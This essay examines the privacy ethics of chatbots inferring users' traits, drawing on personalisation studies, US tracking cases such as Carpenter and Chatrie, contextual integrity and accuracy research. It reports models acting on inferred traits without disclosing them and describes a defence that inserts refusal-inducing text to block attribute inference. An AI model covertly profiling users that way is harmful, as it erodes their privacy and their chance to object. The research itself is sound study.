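
Models often seem to use what they infer about a user without stating it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three models with simulated users who asked about stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits without saying who they were. After conversations full of stereotypically Asian interests, the probe for Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral conversations. When users asked outright about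 their race or another trait, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 per cent of answers. But when a user with the same interests asked Llama 3.1 for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Holmov and colleagues cite similar work by the research organisation Transluce on frontier models, which adapt their behaviour to the user they infer but rarely mention it.

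Some designers want chatbots to use what they infer about users without stating it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the long-term effects of personalised chatbots, instructed its chatbot to show personalisation through content and tone, not by stating what it knew or could infer about the user.

It is often unclear whether a model's reply uses a trait it has inferred about the user or just follows the topic. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five models pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user hinted at their race, gender or age, then asked for five films. In the conditions where the hints had the strongest effect, the films tended to differ more when the models' activations differed more, with correlations as high as 0.87. The researchers don't claim that the models inferred an identity first.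 A user who has mentioned Kwanzaa, an African-American holiday, might get related films because the model is continuing the topic.

Topic also mattered more than identity when Neplenbroek and colleagues added requests for advice to real conversations. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between demographic groups, those for the most distant groups were only $342 apart on average, while those for individual conversations could be up to $20,000 apart. Talking about job hunting or a tight budget led to lower recommendations. So a model might advise the man with the late rent to ask for less money, whether or not anything in it represents "unemployed". If the wrong lies in inferring that he is unemployed, a system that responds only to topic has not committed that wrong, but he is no better off for it.

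The accounts of privacy and its violation give different answers at each stage:

| Stage | In the man's case | Where an account could find a loss or a wrong | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | A probe could read "out of work" from the activations | No loss if only people can know or believe; for Rumbold and Wilson, a wrong only if somebody set out to infer it | Little, so far as these experiments show |
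| Use | The chatbot suggests a lower salary | No further loss until a person works out the reason; any complaint is mostly about the treatment | Reduce it, with uneven results |
| Statement | "Budgeting between jobs" appears in the reply | No loss if he alone reads it; a loss on every account if someone else learns the fact from it | Prevent most of it |
| Storage | The system saves "unemployed" to his user model | A loss once a person reads it; earlier, a possible wrong for Lundgren, Véliz or Munch | Prevent it by not saving |

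Mainz's Inference Principle finds no violation in the inference itself at any stage, provided the company obtained the man's questions legitimately.

The line about budgeting between jobs would alarm most users, yet on the knowledge-based accounts the man loses nothing if he is the only reader, because he already knows that he is out of work. The line may even help him by giving him a chance to object, which he would lose if the chatbot were trained never to say such things. Holmov and colleagues point out that suppressing the statement may not remove the influence of what the model inferred, and may make the user model harder to inspect.

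### How far a developer can prevent it

Storage is the easiest stage to prevent, since a system can answer a question without saving a conclusion about the person who asked. Statement also seems fairly easy to prevent, since the models seldom named a trait when asked directly, but the story about K-pop shows that a reply can reveal a trait without naming it.

Preventing a model from using what it has inferred is harder. When Neplenbroek and colleagues told the model to ignore the user's characteristics, the instruction worked only for political questions. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández had earlier tried pushing activations towards "no information about the user", but replies to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

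Yan and colleagues had more success by removing the direction in the activations associated with a particular kind of hint. In one model, this moved film recommendations away from the hinted identity by up to nine times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics. In another, the instruction sometimes moved them towards it. Removing the direction lowered the models' scores on a standard knowledge test by at most 2.8 percentage points. But the method sometimes removed more than intended, with age-related recommendations falling along with race-related ones. The researchers also note that some adaptation is useful, such as choosing suitable films for a child. A chatbot that ignored every sign of money trouble might fail to tell the man about benefits he could claim.

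They didn't test whether a probe could still read the trait afterwards. The method may therefore make the model behave like Goffman's passengers in the lift, who have noticed one another but act as if they hadn't. Representation may be unavoidable in a system that has to interpret a question about late rent, though none of these studies proves it. If it is unavoidable, the company has roughly the same excuse as a person who has an unbidden thought. If, as Mainz thinks, nobody has to avoid a logic course to protect a neighbour's secrets, a company presumably needn't stop building language models just because they become good at spotting clues.

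This excuse doesn't extend to inferences that a developer requests, for instance by attaching a probe to a model's activations. A developer is also better placed than the sister to limit the effects of an inference. She can't delete her suspicion or stop it from affecting her voice, but a developer can compare a model's replies with and without a clue and try to remove the difference. The studies that succeeded in doing this used small open models.

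Checking can itself threaten privacy. Most of the volunteers who tried Chen and colleagues' dashboard wanted to see the user model, but seven worried about their privacy, and Holmov and colleagues warn that their own method could be used to profile users. No person can easily read a trait in the activations until someone attaches a probe, which puts a label on a screen. Whoever sees that label may come to know the fact, and the man would then lose privacy even on Posner's view.

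## The view that scale changes what an inference does

The arguments so far concern one inference about one person. Another view is that the number of inferences matters. On this view, people may infer things about each other because nobody can infer very much, and that permission doesn't extend to software that can infer nearly everything about nearly everyone. Someone who holds this view accepts claims (a) and (b) but rejects (c). The sister and the chatbot can have the same messages, obtained in the same way, and still differ morally, because she can draw these inferences about a handful of people while the company can draw them about a whole country.

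### Protection that nobody had to enforce

Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, quotes a detective novel in which a murder suspect says he was jogging in Central Park at the time. He tells the detective that hundreds of people were there, but he has no alibi because none of them noticed him. Nissenbaum thinks that most people rely on going unnoticed like this when they go out. She imagines a man whom four people observe on the same day. One sees his chinos and blue polo shirt, another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a fourth sees him on a march for gay and lesbian rights. None of them learns much about him.

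Nissenbaum argues that philosophers long neglected privacy in public, partly because inefficiency and poor memories protected it well enough. They could concede that anyone may look, remember and talk. If a man wears a red sweater into town, he can't expect other people to look away or forget it. Nissenbaum calls this the "knock-down" argument, and replies that it blurs what people have agreed to. Shoppers let other shoppers see into their trolleys, but they haven't agreed to let a company collect the same facts, sell them and model their behaviour. Similarly, a woman who has to let the queue see her buy a pregnancy test hasn't agreed to have her sex life published.

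American lawyers call this kind of protection practical obscurity. The phrase comes from a 1989 case in which the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a man's criminal record from journalists, even though most events in such records are public somewhere. Hardly anyone would have searched courthouses and police stations across the country to find those events.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, developed the idea in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015). They call information obscure when it is hard to find or understand. Obscurity protects information because most people won't bother to overcome it, though a determined investigator can. In an earlier article with Frederic Stutzman, Hartzog listed four things that make information online less obscure: search engines find it, no password protects it, readers can tell whom it concerns, and they have enough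 context to understand it. The brother's question about late rent was safe mainly because it lacked context. An employee who saw it would have learned only that somebody's rent was late. Software that supplies the context from his other questions removes that protection, even if the question never leaves his account.

The argument works only if people's permission to notice things depends on these limits, and it isn't obvious that it does. Suppose the sister has an extraordinary memory and hardly ever misses a clue. Nobody would tell her to look away at family meals. Yet if people may notice things only because they forget a lot and miss some clues, she should have less permission than everyone else. A supporter can answer that she still observes only the few people around her, and that a custom made for ordinary people needn't change for a rare exception. That seems right, but it means that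 the number of people an observer can watch matters more than how perceptive the observer is.

### What it costs to infer

*Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich, is the source of the 85 per cent accuracy figure. It also estimated that language models inferred traits from Reddit profiles at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and in about a 240th of the time. The gap has probably grown since then, because running a model of a given ability has become much cheaper and human reading speed has not changed.

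Suppose an insurer wants to know which of its ten million customers have lost their jobs. A clerk who earns £16 an hour and spends fifteen minutes on each customer costs the insurer £4 per customer. Checking everyone would take 2.5 million hours and cost £40 million, so the insurer won't do it. A hundredfold cut in cost would bring the total down to £400,000, or 4p per customer, and a 240-fold cut in time would bring each check to under four seconds.

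Effort and expense also affect whom people investigate. The sister spends an evening thinking about her brother because she is worried about him. An insurer paying £4 a head would check only the customers it had some reason to suspect, but at 4p it can check everyone and look for reasons afterwards. The effort and expense had roughly the effect of a rule that people need a good reason to investigate someone. They were a poor substitute, since anyone rich or obsessed enough could investigate without a good reason.

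Police in the United States quickly adopted one cheap technique, the geofence warrant, which requires a technology company to hand over data about phones that were near a crime scene. According to the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google received its first such warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Low cost can't fully explain this growth, because officers also had to hear about the technique, but no police force could have sent out 11,000 teams of detectives to find out who had been near a crime scene.

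### From Jones to Chatrie

American judges have argued about cost and scale in a series of cases on tracking. Police in Washington suspected a nightclub owner, Antoine Jones, of dealing cocaine, so they attached a GPS device to a car he used and recorded its movements for 28 days, all on roads where anyone could have seen it. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled against the government because the officers had trespassed on the car.

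Justice Alito agreed with the result for a different reason. He wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". The police would have needed a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft to follow a car for four weeks, so they would have done it only in an unusually important case. People had come to expect that nobody would track them like this. Alito thought the law should protect that expectation once a cheap device had removed the practical obstacle, although he accepted that police could track someone briefly.

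A lower court had already decided the same dispute using what scholars call the mosaic theory, under which many observations together can amount to a search even if none of them is a search alone. The judges pointed out that one trip to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but that trip and a visit to a baby shop a few weeks later reveal more together. The clues at the dinner table combined in the same way. The theory's weakness is that nobody knows how many observations it takes to make a search.

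In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating robberies at Radio Shack shops had obtained a week of location records for suspect Timothy Carpenter's phone without a warrant. The records logged the phone about 101 times a day and placed it only within an area of at least an eighth of a square mile, but the Court still held that obtaining them was a search. Root (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case*, quotes the Court's view that nobody gives up all constitutional protection "by venturing into the public sphere". The Court also stressed that phone companies keep such records about everyone, so police could reconstruct the past movements of someone they had not already decided to follow.

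The justices left open whether police could freely take a smaller amount of data. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) identifies this as the central issue in *Chatrie*, which concerned only a few hours of data. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police used a geofence warrant to get Google's data on phones within 150 metres. Google found 19 phones, gave the police two hours of movements for nine of them and named the owners of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that such a short record reveals little about anyone's life, since a stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why the person went.

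In June 2026 six of the nine US Supreme Court justices concluded that the police had carried out a search, and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant made it lawful. Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, thought that the length of the extract mattered little when the police could select it from a record of all a person's movements. She set no limit in hours. If the limit were six, she asked, could an officer request the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12.30 to 6.30 p.m.? In her view, access to such a record gave the government a "virtual panopticon", a term taken from the design for a prison in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time. Under the mosaic theory, scale is how much an observer has learned about one person, but for Kagan it is how much the observer could look up about anyone, even if they look up very little.

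Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result because he regarded the data as Chatrie's property. He found Kagan's reasoning unpersuasive, and asked why two hours of digital tracking should invade someone's privacy when an officer tailing him for two hours would not. The puzzle about the sister and the chatbot is similar, with the officer in the sister's role. Kagan's opinion suggests an answer, since an officer in a car can't follow everyone or go back in time to follow someone.

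Alito himself dissented in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. He thought the data on Chatrie covered too short a time, Chatrie had voluntarily given it to Google, and legislatures should take the lead on new technology. So one can believe that the high cost of surveillance used to protect people and still doubt that judges should replace that protection.

These cases limit how the government obtains records. They don't restrict companies or address reasoning about records. Kagan also said that phone users had "not truly shared" their movements with Google, because they didn't want it to see or use them in the ordinary sense, whereas the brother wanted the chatbot to read his questions. The legal argument therefore gives little support to a rule against drawing one conclusion about one user, but more to restrictions on a searchable collection of conclusions about millions.

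### The same fact in different hands

Contextual integrity offers another reason to treat the sister and the chatbot differently. Nissenbaum observes that people describe their symptoms to doctors and their finances to loan officers, but object when information ends up where it doesn't belong, even if it is as ordinary as a shopping list. The two cases compare as follows on the theory's five parts.

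| Part | When the sister notices | When the chatbot infers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The brother | The brother |
| Sender | The brother, by text message | The brother, in the chat |
| Recipient | One relative | A company's system, and anyone the company gives access |
| Type of information | Questions about meals and rent, and then his unemployment | The same |
| Terms of transmission | The confidence that people expect within a family | To get an answer, and otherwise whatever the company's terms allow |

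The recipient and the terms differ, but the theory is awkward to apply to inference because the brother sent only his questions, not the fact that he is out of work. If we consider only the flow of the questions, we overlook the inference. We could instead treat the conclusion as new information and ask whether the recipient should have it. Nissenbaum seems to favour this approach, since she complains that profiles contain facts inferred from people's disclosures as well as the disclosures themselves. A chatbot might then properly conclude that a man is unemployed in order to suggest cheap dinners, but not in order to help an insurer set his premium. That judgement depends heavily on where the conclusion is sent next.

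She also admits that the theory can't rest on custom alone. If norms were only what people are used to, companies could make profiling acceptable by doing it until everyone stopped minding. So at least some norms must protect something valuable, such as people's ability to have different kinds of relationships. There is hardly any settled custom for chatbots, and researchers have begun asking users instead.

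Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built software that showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a language model could infer from their own chat histories. Each participant chose six inferences that stood out to them, and the software added six that it had scored as especially sensitive. This left 215 inferences for participants to rate, because one was missing.

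On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' average comfort was 4.0, and they reported more curiosity than distress. But 14 of the 18 gave at least one inference a 1 or a 2. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences averaged 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. One woman learned that the software had inferred she might be socially isolated. She didn't say it was wrong, but she hadn't expected the software to infer this from her chats.

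Participants' answers about recipients fit contextual integrity well. Average comfort was 3.75 if the chatbot's provider used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to choose advertisements, and 2.34 if outside software used it to act on the participant's behalf. The fact and the evidence were the same in all three cases. But each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so participants may have objected to the advertising rather than to the advertisers. They were also less comfortable with the provider using inferences about their relationships (3.11) than about their interests (4.17). One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

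A study of eighteen people can show that a reaction exists, and that someone may accept an inference from one recipient but not from another, but not how common either reaction is. The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and they were willing to load their chats into a research tool, which more worried users might have refused to do. The 215 ratings aren't independent, since each person supplied about twelve. The researchers' own software made the inferences, so the study doesn't show what ChatGPT would infer about anyone. Monteiro and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

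### What people can foresee

If the brother can't predict what software will infer, he can't hold back the clues, so on Hanin's account he is less likely to have forfeited his right through carelessness.

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well people predict such inferences. (PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.) They recruited 240 US adults and gave each four short texts from a set of 32. Each text was a synthetic imitation of an online comment, from which language models could infer one of eight traits, such as age, income or occupation. Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each trait. The researchers then revealed the answer, asked how concerned participants would be about including the text in a chatbot conversation, and had them rewrite it to block the inference.

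On average, participants identified the inferable trait 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for random answers. They did best with location, at 67 per cent, and worst with occupation, at 21 per cent. The researchers also calculated a score that gave equal weight to spotting the right trait and ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58, only slightly better than the 0.5 they would have scored by answering "unlikely" every time, as if models could infer nothing. Random answers would have scored 0.4.

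Even when participants knew what a text revealed, their rewrites blocked the inference in only 28 per cent of cases, while ChatGPT's blocked it in 50 per cent with the same information. In one text, a man mentioned that people respected him more for driving them around, which suggested that he was a taxi driver. One participant changed this to giving people rides, which kept the clue. Participants often paraphrased like this. They did better when they removed a detail or made it vaguer. To hide where she was born, a woman who writes to a chatbot about her mother's shakshuka, a dish of eggs and tomatoes, would have to realise that the name of the dish points to her birthplace.

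The sample is large enough to suggest that many American adults misjudge what models can infer from short texts. Lack of education is unlikely to explain this, because nearly three-quarters of participants had at least a four-year degree and the researchers found no link between education and scores. The texts were about invented strangers, so people might perform differently with their own conversations. The use of strangers may also be why concern hardly varied between traits, unlike in the study by Monteiro and colleagues.

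More importantly for the argument about scale, Wang and colleagues didn't test whether people are any better at predicting what a friend will infer. The brother may be just as surprised by what his sister infers. The study shows that machine inferences are hard to foresee, but not that they are harder to foresee than human ones. Unpredictability is also different from scale. Annabel couldn't have predicted what Sherlock Holmes would infer from her stories, even though he was only one man at a party. A rule that allowed only foreseeable inferences would therefore prohibit Holmes's inferences as well as the software's.

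### A million clerks and one laptop

Suppose a government in a country of 70 million people hires a million perceptive clerks. Each clerk reads the letters and forms that 70 citizens have freely sent to public offices, and works out who is ill, pregnant or out of work. Humans make every inference, and each clerk covers no more people than a village postmaster might, so none individually does much more than an observant neighbour. Most people would still find the scheme alarming, probably about as alarming as software that did the same job.

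At the other extreme, a man runs a language model on a laptop with no internet connection. He asks it about cheap dinners and late rent, and it infers that he is out of work. It may be better at this than any of the clerks, but it works only for him and cannot pass the inference on to anyone else, so it is hard to see who has been wronged. Google made a somewhat similar change in July 2025, when it began storing Location History on users' own devices instead of its servers. A phone can still record where its owner goes, but Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

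If the clerks are worse than the laptop, then the wrong doesn't depend on whether a machine draws the inference. But the comparison doesn't yet show that the number of inferences matters, because the clerks also have an employer, a common purpose and presumably records. Suppose they had none of these, and each clerk drew conclusions out of curiosity about 70 people who had written to him, took no notes and told nobody. There would be as many inferences as before, but most of the reason for alarm would be gone, since an ordinary country may already have a million perceptive people who keep their thoughts to themselves.

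The number of inferences seems to matter mainly when someone can combine them. Nissenbaum quotes a 1985 article by the computer scientist Larry Hunter, who imagined writing down everything he saw from his window while all his neighbours did the same. Nobody minds people looking out of their windows, but if the neighbours compared notes, they would have a detailed profile of everyone who had walked past. Hunter thought such a record would change how people behaved in public, even if nobody used it.

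Suppose the laptop's owner gives it three years of his former girlfriend's public posts and asks whether she is pregnant. Many people would think he had wronged her, even though he investigated only one person and pooled nothing with anyone. Rumbold and Wilson can explain why, since he set out to learn something she presumably wanted to keep private. The view that scale makes the difference can't explain it, so scale is at most one of the things that can make an inference objectionable.

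### Whether permissible acts can add up to a wrong

Acts that are acceptable one at a time can be wrong together, like the four hundred telephone calls to a former partner. This can also hold when different people do them. If a footbridge can hold ten people, each of twenty walkers may cross it, but they may not all cross at once. Mainz would ask how a million permissible inferences could amount to anything impermissible. A supporter of the argument from scale can therefore reply that each neighbour may look out of the window on the understanding that nobody is compiling what they all see.

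The question has even less force when one company makes all the inferences. The company decides once to run the software on everybody, rather than choosing ten million separate times to think about a customer, and we can ask directly whether that one decision is acceptable.

None of this shows that the total is wrong. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM called Lotus Marketplace: Households, with actual and inferred information about some 120 million Americans, including their income, marital status and likely purchases. About 30,000 people wrote to protest, and the companies cancelled it in January 1991. Executives maintained that it would not have violated anyone's privacy, since it would have used only public, non-sensitive information. Nissenbaum thinks they overlooked that compiling such a profile nearly always moves information out of the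 setting where it belonged, and that the finished profile exposes people much more than the separate facts do, so that others can target and perhaps manipulate them.

It is harder to say whom the scale itself wrongs. If a company profiled the brother and nobody else, he would probably be more frightened than if it profiled ten million people. Adding the others doesn't obviously make things worse for him. The complaint may then be about living in a society where anyone can look up anyone, which is more like a complaint about pollution than about assault. It could justify strict laws. But claim (b) is that a machine's inference sometimes violates a right, and a harm to society in general doesn't establish that the company violated any of the brother's rights.

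One reply is that the other people do affect him, because software can connect late rent and weekday lunches with unemployment only after learning from many people's words. But the model on the laptop needed the same training, and using it seemed to wrong nobody. A better reply is that the brother himself has become less obscure. No employee would have spent fifteen minutes on his questions about lentils, whereas the company can now find out what they reveal with almost no effort. He can complain about this on his own behalf, but his complaint is about how easily the company could find out, so he could make it before any software had inferred anything about him.

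## Accuracy, and errors repeated across millions of users

A company may need almost no effort to infer something intimate from a man's questions, and still get it wrong. Some people object to AI inference because it makes mistakes, and others because it makes so few that nothing stays private. Either objection could explain why his sister is different, since she might read him better than software does, or so badly that he has little to fear from her. So it helps to know how accurately people make these inferences.

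### How well people read each other

The psychologist William Ickes developed a way to score people's guesses about each other's thoughts. He filmed two people talking, then had them watch the film in separate rooms. Each person stopped the film wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling and wrote it down. Each then watched the film again, stopping where the other person had, and guessed what the other had written. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, which used this kind of scoring, judges gave 2 points to a guess with essentially the right content, 1 to a similar one and 0 to anything else. Someone who makes ten guesses and gets two right and two nearly right earns 6 points out of 20, or 30 per cent.

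In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes said that close friends also average 30 per cent. Strangers average 20 per cent, against a baseline of about 5, and the highest scores seem to be around 60. Epley, in *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want*, quotes Ickes as saying that close friends and married couples score up to 35 per cent. The men in the couples study averaged only 20 per cent for their partners' thoughts, though scores from different studies are just roughly comparable.

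People also overestimate how well they know each other. Epley and his colleagues asked one partner in each couple how far they agreed with 20 statements, such as that the family was too heavily in debt, on a scale from 1 to 7. The other partner predicted the answers. Random guessing would have got 2.85 answers exactly right. The predicting partners, who had been in the relationship for about ten years on average, got 4.9 right but thought they had got 12.6 right.

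In another experiment that Epley describes, people watched videos of speakers who were either lying or telling the truth about whether they had HIV. The viewers thought they had been right 70 per cent of the time, but they were right 52 per cent of the time, when chance would have given 50 per cent. Learning more about the speaker made them more confident but no more accurate.

Friends may do better in daily life than in these tests. Ickes's participants had to guess at every stopping point, whereas a friend can wait for strong evidence before forming a judgement.

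People learn more about what someone is thinking from his words than from his face. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) reviews experiments in which people who only heard a speaker inferred his thoughts about as well as people who also saw him. People who saw him but couldn't hear his words did worse even than those who had only a transcript. A chatbot that reads typed messages therefore misses less information than one might expect.

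Brief observation can also be informative. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 38 results in which people watched someone for under five minutes and predicted an outcome, such as how effective a teacher was. The overall correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.39, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect match. Predictions were no more accurate in studies where people watched for longer.

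A correlation *r* is easier to picture as a success rate. If predictions and outcomes together follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of putting someone on the correct side of the average is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the angle in radians. For a correlation of 0.39 this is 63 per cent, compared with 50 for a coin.

### Likes and faces

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, compared how well people and computers judge personality. It used 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. Software predicted their traits from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook, and some of their Facebook friends filled in a questionnaire about them. Bownds (2015), in *Computers judge personality more*, quotes correlations of 0.56 for the software and 0.49 for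 the friends. By the formula above, the software would put someone on the correct side of the average 69 per cent of the time, and a friend would 66 per cent of the time.

According to Stanford News (2015), only a spouse came close to matching the computer. But the software had learned from thousands of questionnaires how people with particular likes describe themselves, while the friends had no such training. The traits were also broad, such as extraversion, and people don't usually try to hide them.

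Sexual orientation is a more sensitive trait. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* (2018), Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used 35,326 photographs from a dating site, where users had said whether they were looking for men or women. Given one photograph of a gay person and one of a straight person, the software correctly identified which was which 81 per cent of the time for men and 71 per cent for women. Human judges were right 61 and 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

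Half the people in that task were gay, a much higher share than in the population. Wang and Kosinski also considered a group of 1,000 men of whom about 70 were gay. Of the 100 whom the software rated most likely to be gay, 47 were, so it was wrong about the other 53.

Critics also doubted that the software had found anything in the shape of people's faces. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that their results fitted a theory about hormones before birth. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell reported a survey of 8,000 Americans about things like make-up, glasses and facial hair, and found that the answers to a few yes-or-no questions could predict orientation nearly as well as the software.

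Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, reproduced two of the original models using 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. The better one correctly classified 68 per cent of the men and 77 per cent of the women. A model given only heavily blurred faces still reached 63 and 72 per cent, which suggests that colour and brightness carry much of the information.

A man who wants to keep his orientation private has little reason to care whether the software inferred it from his jaw or his glasses. A more important limit is that the software learned from people who had stated their orientation on a dating site, so the results don't show how well it would work on men who hide theirs and may choose their photographs more carefully.

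### Language models

Staab and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was 85 per cent accurate when it had one guess at each of eight traits, including income and relationship status, from the comments of 520 Reddit profiles. Its first three guesses included the right answer about 95 per cent of the time. A guess counted as right if it matched the label chosen by human annotators, who had read the profiles and labelled the traits they were reasonably sure of. The test therefore used facts that a careful person could infer, and it couldn't have shown that the model was more accurate than the annotators.

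Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, compared models with 20 graduate students in computer science. Both groups inferred twelve traits from the posts and pictures of synthetic social media users, and other language models scored the answers. The students could use search engines and even language models. The paper gives averages of 54 per cent for Gemini, the best model, and 37 for the students, but Gemini's twelve scores in fact average 49. The scores of the other three models average between 39 and 42. Gemini and the students compared as follows, in per cent:

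| Trait | Students | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbies | 17 | 57 |
| Age | 22 | 61 |
| Shopping habits | 13 | 50 |
| Occupation | 55 | 92 |
| Religious belief | 30 | 55 |
| Location | 56 | 57 |
| Sex | 100 | 100 |
| Health | 50 | 50 |
| Income | 0 | 0 |
| Appearance | 38 | 33 |
| Relationship status | 30 | 21 |
| Education | 35 | 17 |

Gemini's lead came mostly from facts people often mention freely, such as their hobbies. On health, income, religious belief and relationship status, the four traits that most clearly count as intimate, it averaged 31 per cent and the students 27.5. The study had only 20 students and no real users, so small gaps on single traits mean little. The difference in time was clearer, with the students taking 486 minutes, Gemini 196 and the fastest model 57.

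Scores like these also depend on whether a model answers at all, not only on what it can infer. When Li and colleagues tested six models on text without pictures, the models scored an average of 19 per cent at inferring users' sex. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, so the models probably often gave no answer.

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested open models that inferred traits with about 50 per cent accuracy on test collections that included synthetic comments and profiles. When the researchers disguised the most revealing words and added text designed to make the models refuse, accuracy fell below 5 per cent, though part of the drop came from refusals rather than wrong answers.

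Results are weaker for real people who have reported their own traits. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' test on such people, Kimi K2.6 did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of seven traits. However, the test gave the model a single conversation, and a company may hold years of them. Wang and colleagues note a shortage of real-world datasets for testing such inferences, so published scores often depend on invented people or on labels that annotators inferred. The scores also become outdated quickly. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o and its contemporaries, which newer models have overtaken.

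### What two chatbots told a reporter

In July 2026 a New York Times reporter asked ChatGPT and Gemini what they had inferred about him that he had never told them. His account, republished in The Indian Express, lists the guesses he considered correct. One was that he had a long-term foot problem, a reasonable inference because he had asked about remedies for toe pain several times over the past year.

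Another guess was that the reporter was "addicted to the illusion of control", because he had once asked how long a loaf of homemade sourdough takes to cool. Relaxed bakers ask that too, so the question barely suggests a need for control. The reporter counted the guess as correct, and he may well be a perfectionist, but the guess still went far beyond the evidence.

His agreement is also a weak test of accuracy. In the late 1940s the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students what he said were individual personality sketches. They rated the sketches 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy on average, although they had all received the same text, which included a line about tending to be critical of themselves. ChatGPT told the reporter that he might be hard on himself when things didn't turn out perfectly, and he called this accurate. A better test would have been to mix his profile with those of other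 fathers in their early forties and ask his wife to pick it out.

The foot problem and Gemini's guess about where he lived are easier to check. Gemini inferred from his motorcycle, a car he worked on and a rusty patio table that he probably had a house in the Oakland hills, not a flat downtown.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), human judges read conversations between users and an AI assistant and decided whether the attributes that software had extracted made sense. When the judges had doubts, GPT-5.4 suggested reasons for them. Its instructions mentioned several possible faults, including combining weak clues into too strong a claim and mistaking a temporary task for a stable trait. A chatbot would make the second mistake if the sister asked it about late rent on her brother's behalf and it concluded that she was in debt.

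### A small error rate and ten million people

Even a low error rate produces many errors when software checks enough people. Suppose a company looks for signs of pregnancy in 10 million customers, 2 per cent of whom are pregnant. The signs appear in 30 per cent of the pregnant customers and 0.5 per cent of the others. The system correctly flags 60,000 people (30 per cent of 200,000) and wrongly flags 49,000 (0.5 per cent of 9.8 million), so only 55 per cent of the people it flags are pregnant.

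The company could still advertise an accuracy of 98.1 per cent, because the system is right about nearly everyone it doesn't mark. A system that never marked anybody would score 98 per cent.

Suppose a friend is as accurate as the company and has 30 acquaintances, the same share of whom are pregnant. She can expect about 0.15 false alarms, so roughly six out of seven such friends would never wrongly suspect anyone, even though their method is no better than the company's.

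About 333,000 friends with 30 acquaintances each would cover the same 10 million people and raise the same 49,000 false alarms, so large scale does not produce more errors per person. But the company can estimate the total before it starts, while no friend can foresee that she will misjudge somebody. This gives the company more reason to ask whether its purpose justifies the mistakes. The friend can also ask the person, or wait a few months, without anyone else learning what she suspected.

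### One mistake in many places

The 49,000 wouldn't be a random sample either. If the system treats avoiding alcohol as a sign of pregnancy, it will tend to misjudge women who avoid alcohol for religious reasons or because of a medicine. A million copies of the model will repeat that mistake wherever those clues appear, whereas different friends have different blind spots. Ickes told Bye that abusive husbands read a distressed woman much less accurately than other husbands did, because they expected women to think hostile things about men. If one such man misreads a woman, she can at least hope that the next person will understand her.

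Suppose a woman applies to ten firms, each with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that she is pregnant. If ten managers make independent mistakes, one will be wrong on average, and the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If the firms run copies of one model on the same facts, and the copies always agree, the average is still one wrong conclusion, but there is a 10 per cent chance that every firm is wrong and a 90 per cent chance that none is. Among a million such women, about 100,000 would face the same mistake at all ten firms.

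People whose errors are independent can also correct each other. If one friend thinks a woman is pregnant and four who have seen the same signs disagree, the first has reason to reconsider. Asking five copies of a model adds almost nothing to asking one, although their agreement may look like five opinions. In the study by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, computer models agreed with each other more than human judges did, and some of that agreement may be on errors. Switching to another company's chatbot may not help much. When The Straits Times tested three chatbots on its invented user Marcus, they made similar inferences with slight differences.

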